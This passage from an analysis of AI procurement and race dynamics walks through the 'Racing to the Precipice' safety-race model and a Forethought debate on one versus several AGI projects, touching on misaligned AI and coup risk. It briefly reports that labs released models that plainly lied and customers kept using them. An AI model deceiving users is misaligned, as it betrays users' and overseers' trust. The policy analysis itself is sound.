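Anthropic also estimated in the prospectus that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. Its revenue for the first nine months was $33.3 billion, so this would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, about 20 times the Pentagon's yearly ceiling. Many of these customers may have broken rules unrelated to weapons or hacking. Even so, ordinary sales give far more unvetted people access to capable models than government contracts do.

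### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known mathematical model of how rivals might cut corners. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and only its safety level affects the outcome. If the winner chose 0.7, the AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

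A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own precautions. In their simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own, so all *n* teams choose the same safety level. The calculation then goes as follows:

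1. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.
4. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(e × n). If that comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

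Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the precautions each takes, unless µ is high enough for all to stay completely safe. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less reason to care about the risk it would run if it won.

When each team knows its own capability but not the others', weaker teams take bigger risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. When all capabilities are public, the result depends on the gap between the best team and the second best. If the gap is 0.3 and e = 1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3, because the second team could catch up only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader takes more risk when the gap is smaller.

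The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to two and four teams with e = 1. When µ is 2, the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. When µ is 10, capability matters far more than taking risks.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 4 teams, µ = 2 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 4 teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
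| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 60% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 61% | 10% | 18% |

More teams usually mean a higher chance of disaster. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut their precautions, and the winner is less likely to be weak with four teams than with fewer.

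Knowing about capabilities also makes the race in this table more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. But when enmity and µ are both low, making everyone's capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

Reducing enmity can lower the risk about as much as removing teams. If µ is 2 and everyone's capabilities are public, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk with four teams from 61 to 39 per cent. Removing two of the four teams while leaving e at 1 cuts it to 42 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

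### Why government contracts fit the model badly

In the model, going from two teams to four means two more teams join the race. The four labs that signed with the Pentagon were already in it. A contract adds a team only if the lab would otherwise have closed or stopped training models, as Aleph Alpha did.

The model also assumes that the winner takes the whole prize. A government can instead split its business among several labs and divide it again every year. A lab then loses less by coming second, so in principle this could make labs a little more willing to take precautions than a single exclusive contract would. But the effect of $100 million a year must be tiny when a lab's private customers pay it billions every quarter.

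In the model, precautions can only slow a team down. But a government can make them a condition of winning a contract, for example by testing each AI model before buying it and rejecting labs that fail. A government can also discourage precautions. Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models rewards haste, and officials who demand fewer safeguards may push labs to compete by dropping them. Contract terms like these could affect safety more than the number of labs under contract.

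The finding about information is a poor argument for secrecy in procurement. Labs already learn much about each other's capabilities from published benchmarks, so they are probably closest to the case where every lab's capability is public. Officials could make the race slightly worse by publishing detailed rankings from their own tests, but they could report a lab's security failures without revealing how capable its next model will be. Armstrong and colleagues have no data from real races, so their percentages show the direction of an effect under their assumptions but don't estimate its size.

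### One project or several

In a paper for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine whether the West should have one AGI project or several. They think merging Western labs, as Aschenbrenner proposes, might reduce racing among them by less than it seems, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation could slow the labs even if they stayed separate. They also think a government that justifies the merger as a way to beat China will find it politically harder to slow down later, even with a longer lead.

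Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to a single project is that it would hold too much power, which would also make a coup easier. It would have no rivals with the expertise and incentive to expose its wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models widely, so everyone else would have weaker AI. A president could also work more closely with one project than with five. A law could require the project to share access and submit to outside checks, but they point out that a government can reverse that law, whereas a lab with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

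Buying from several labs preserves only some of these benefits. The labs remain separate companies that can criticise one another. But if they all depend on the same defence department and accept the same terms, they become less independent of the government, and the number of labs becomes a worse measure of how widely power is spread.

Hadshar and Davidson say they are very uncertain about their conclusion against centralising, and they list ways it could be wrong. It might be possible to secure one project but not several. Regulation might fail to slow the race among Western labs. The danger of losing control of AI might outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with its makers' goals) below 10 per cent, and say many others put it higher. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent could accept most of their reasoning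 and still prefer one project.

The strongest reply in favour of centralising comes from a commenter on an online copy of Forethought's paper. The commenter compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are aligned AIs and others are misaligned. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. One bad draw could be catastrophic, and an aligned AI built three months earlier might not prevent the damage, because destroying things is often easier than protecting them. If each draw carries a 5 per cent risk of a misaligned AI, four independent draws carry an 18.5 per cent risk of at least one, by the same arithmetic as in the theft example. The commenter therefore wants few draws, with a careful inspection after each.

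One of the paper's authors, apparently Davidson, answered that one good lab could also save the rest. It might find a way to align AI and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power, which would make every lab more careful. The commenter thought companies would be reluctant to share such valuable secrets with competitors, and later pointed out that labs had released models that plainly lied and customers kept using them. The author agreed that this was discouraging, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

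They disagreed less than it first appears. The commenter argued that if a government decides who may train which models and when, it has effectively centralised AI development, even if several companies do the work. The author described this as regulation, and the paper suggests that a central body might have to approve the training of much more capable models. Both would more readily accept several labs if they were strictly controlled.

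A procurement office has little influence over how many new models labs train, because labs would keep to much the same schedule if the Pentagon cancelled every contract. The exceptions are versions built specially for a government, where officials can decide how many to order and insist on testing each one before ordering the next.
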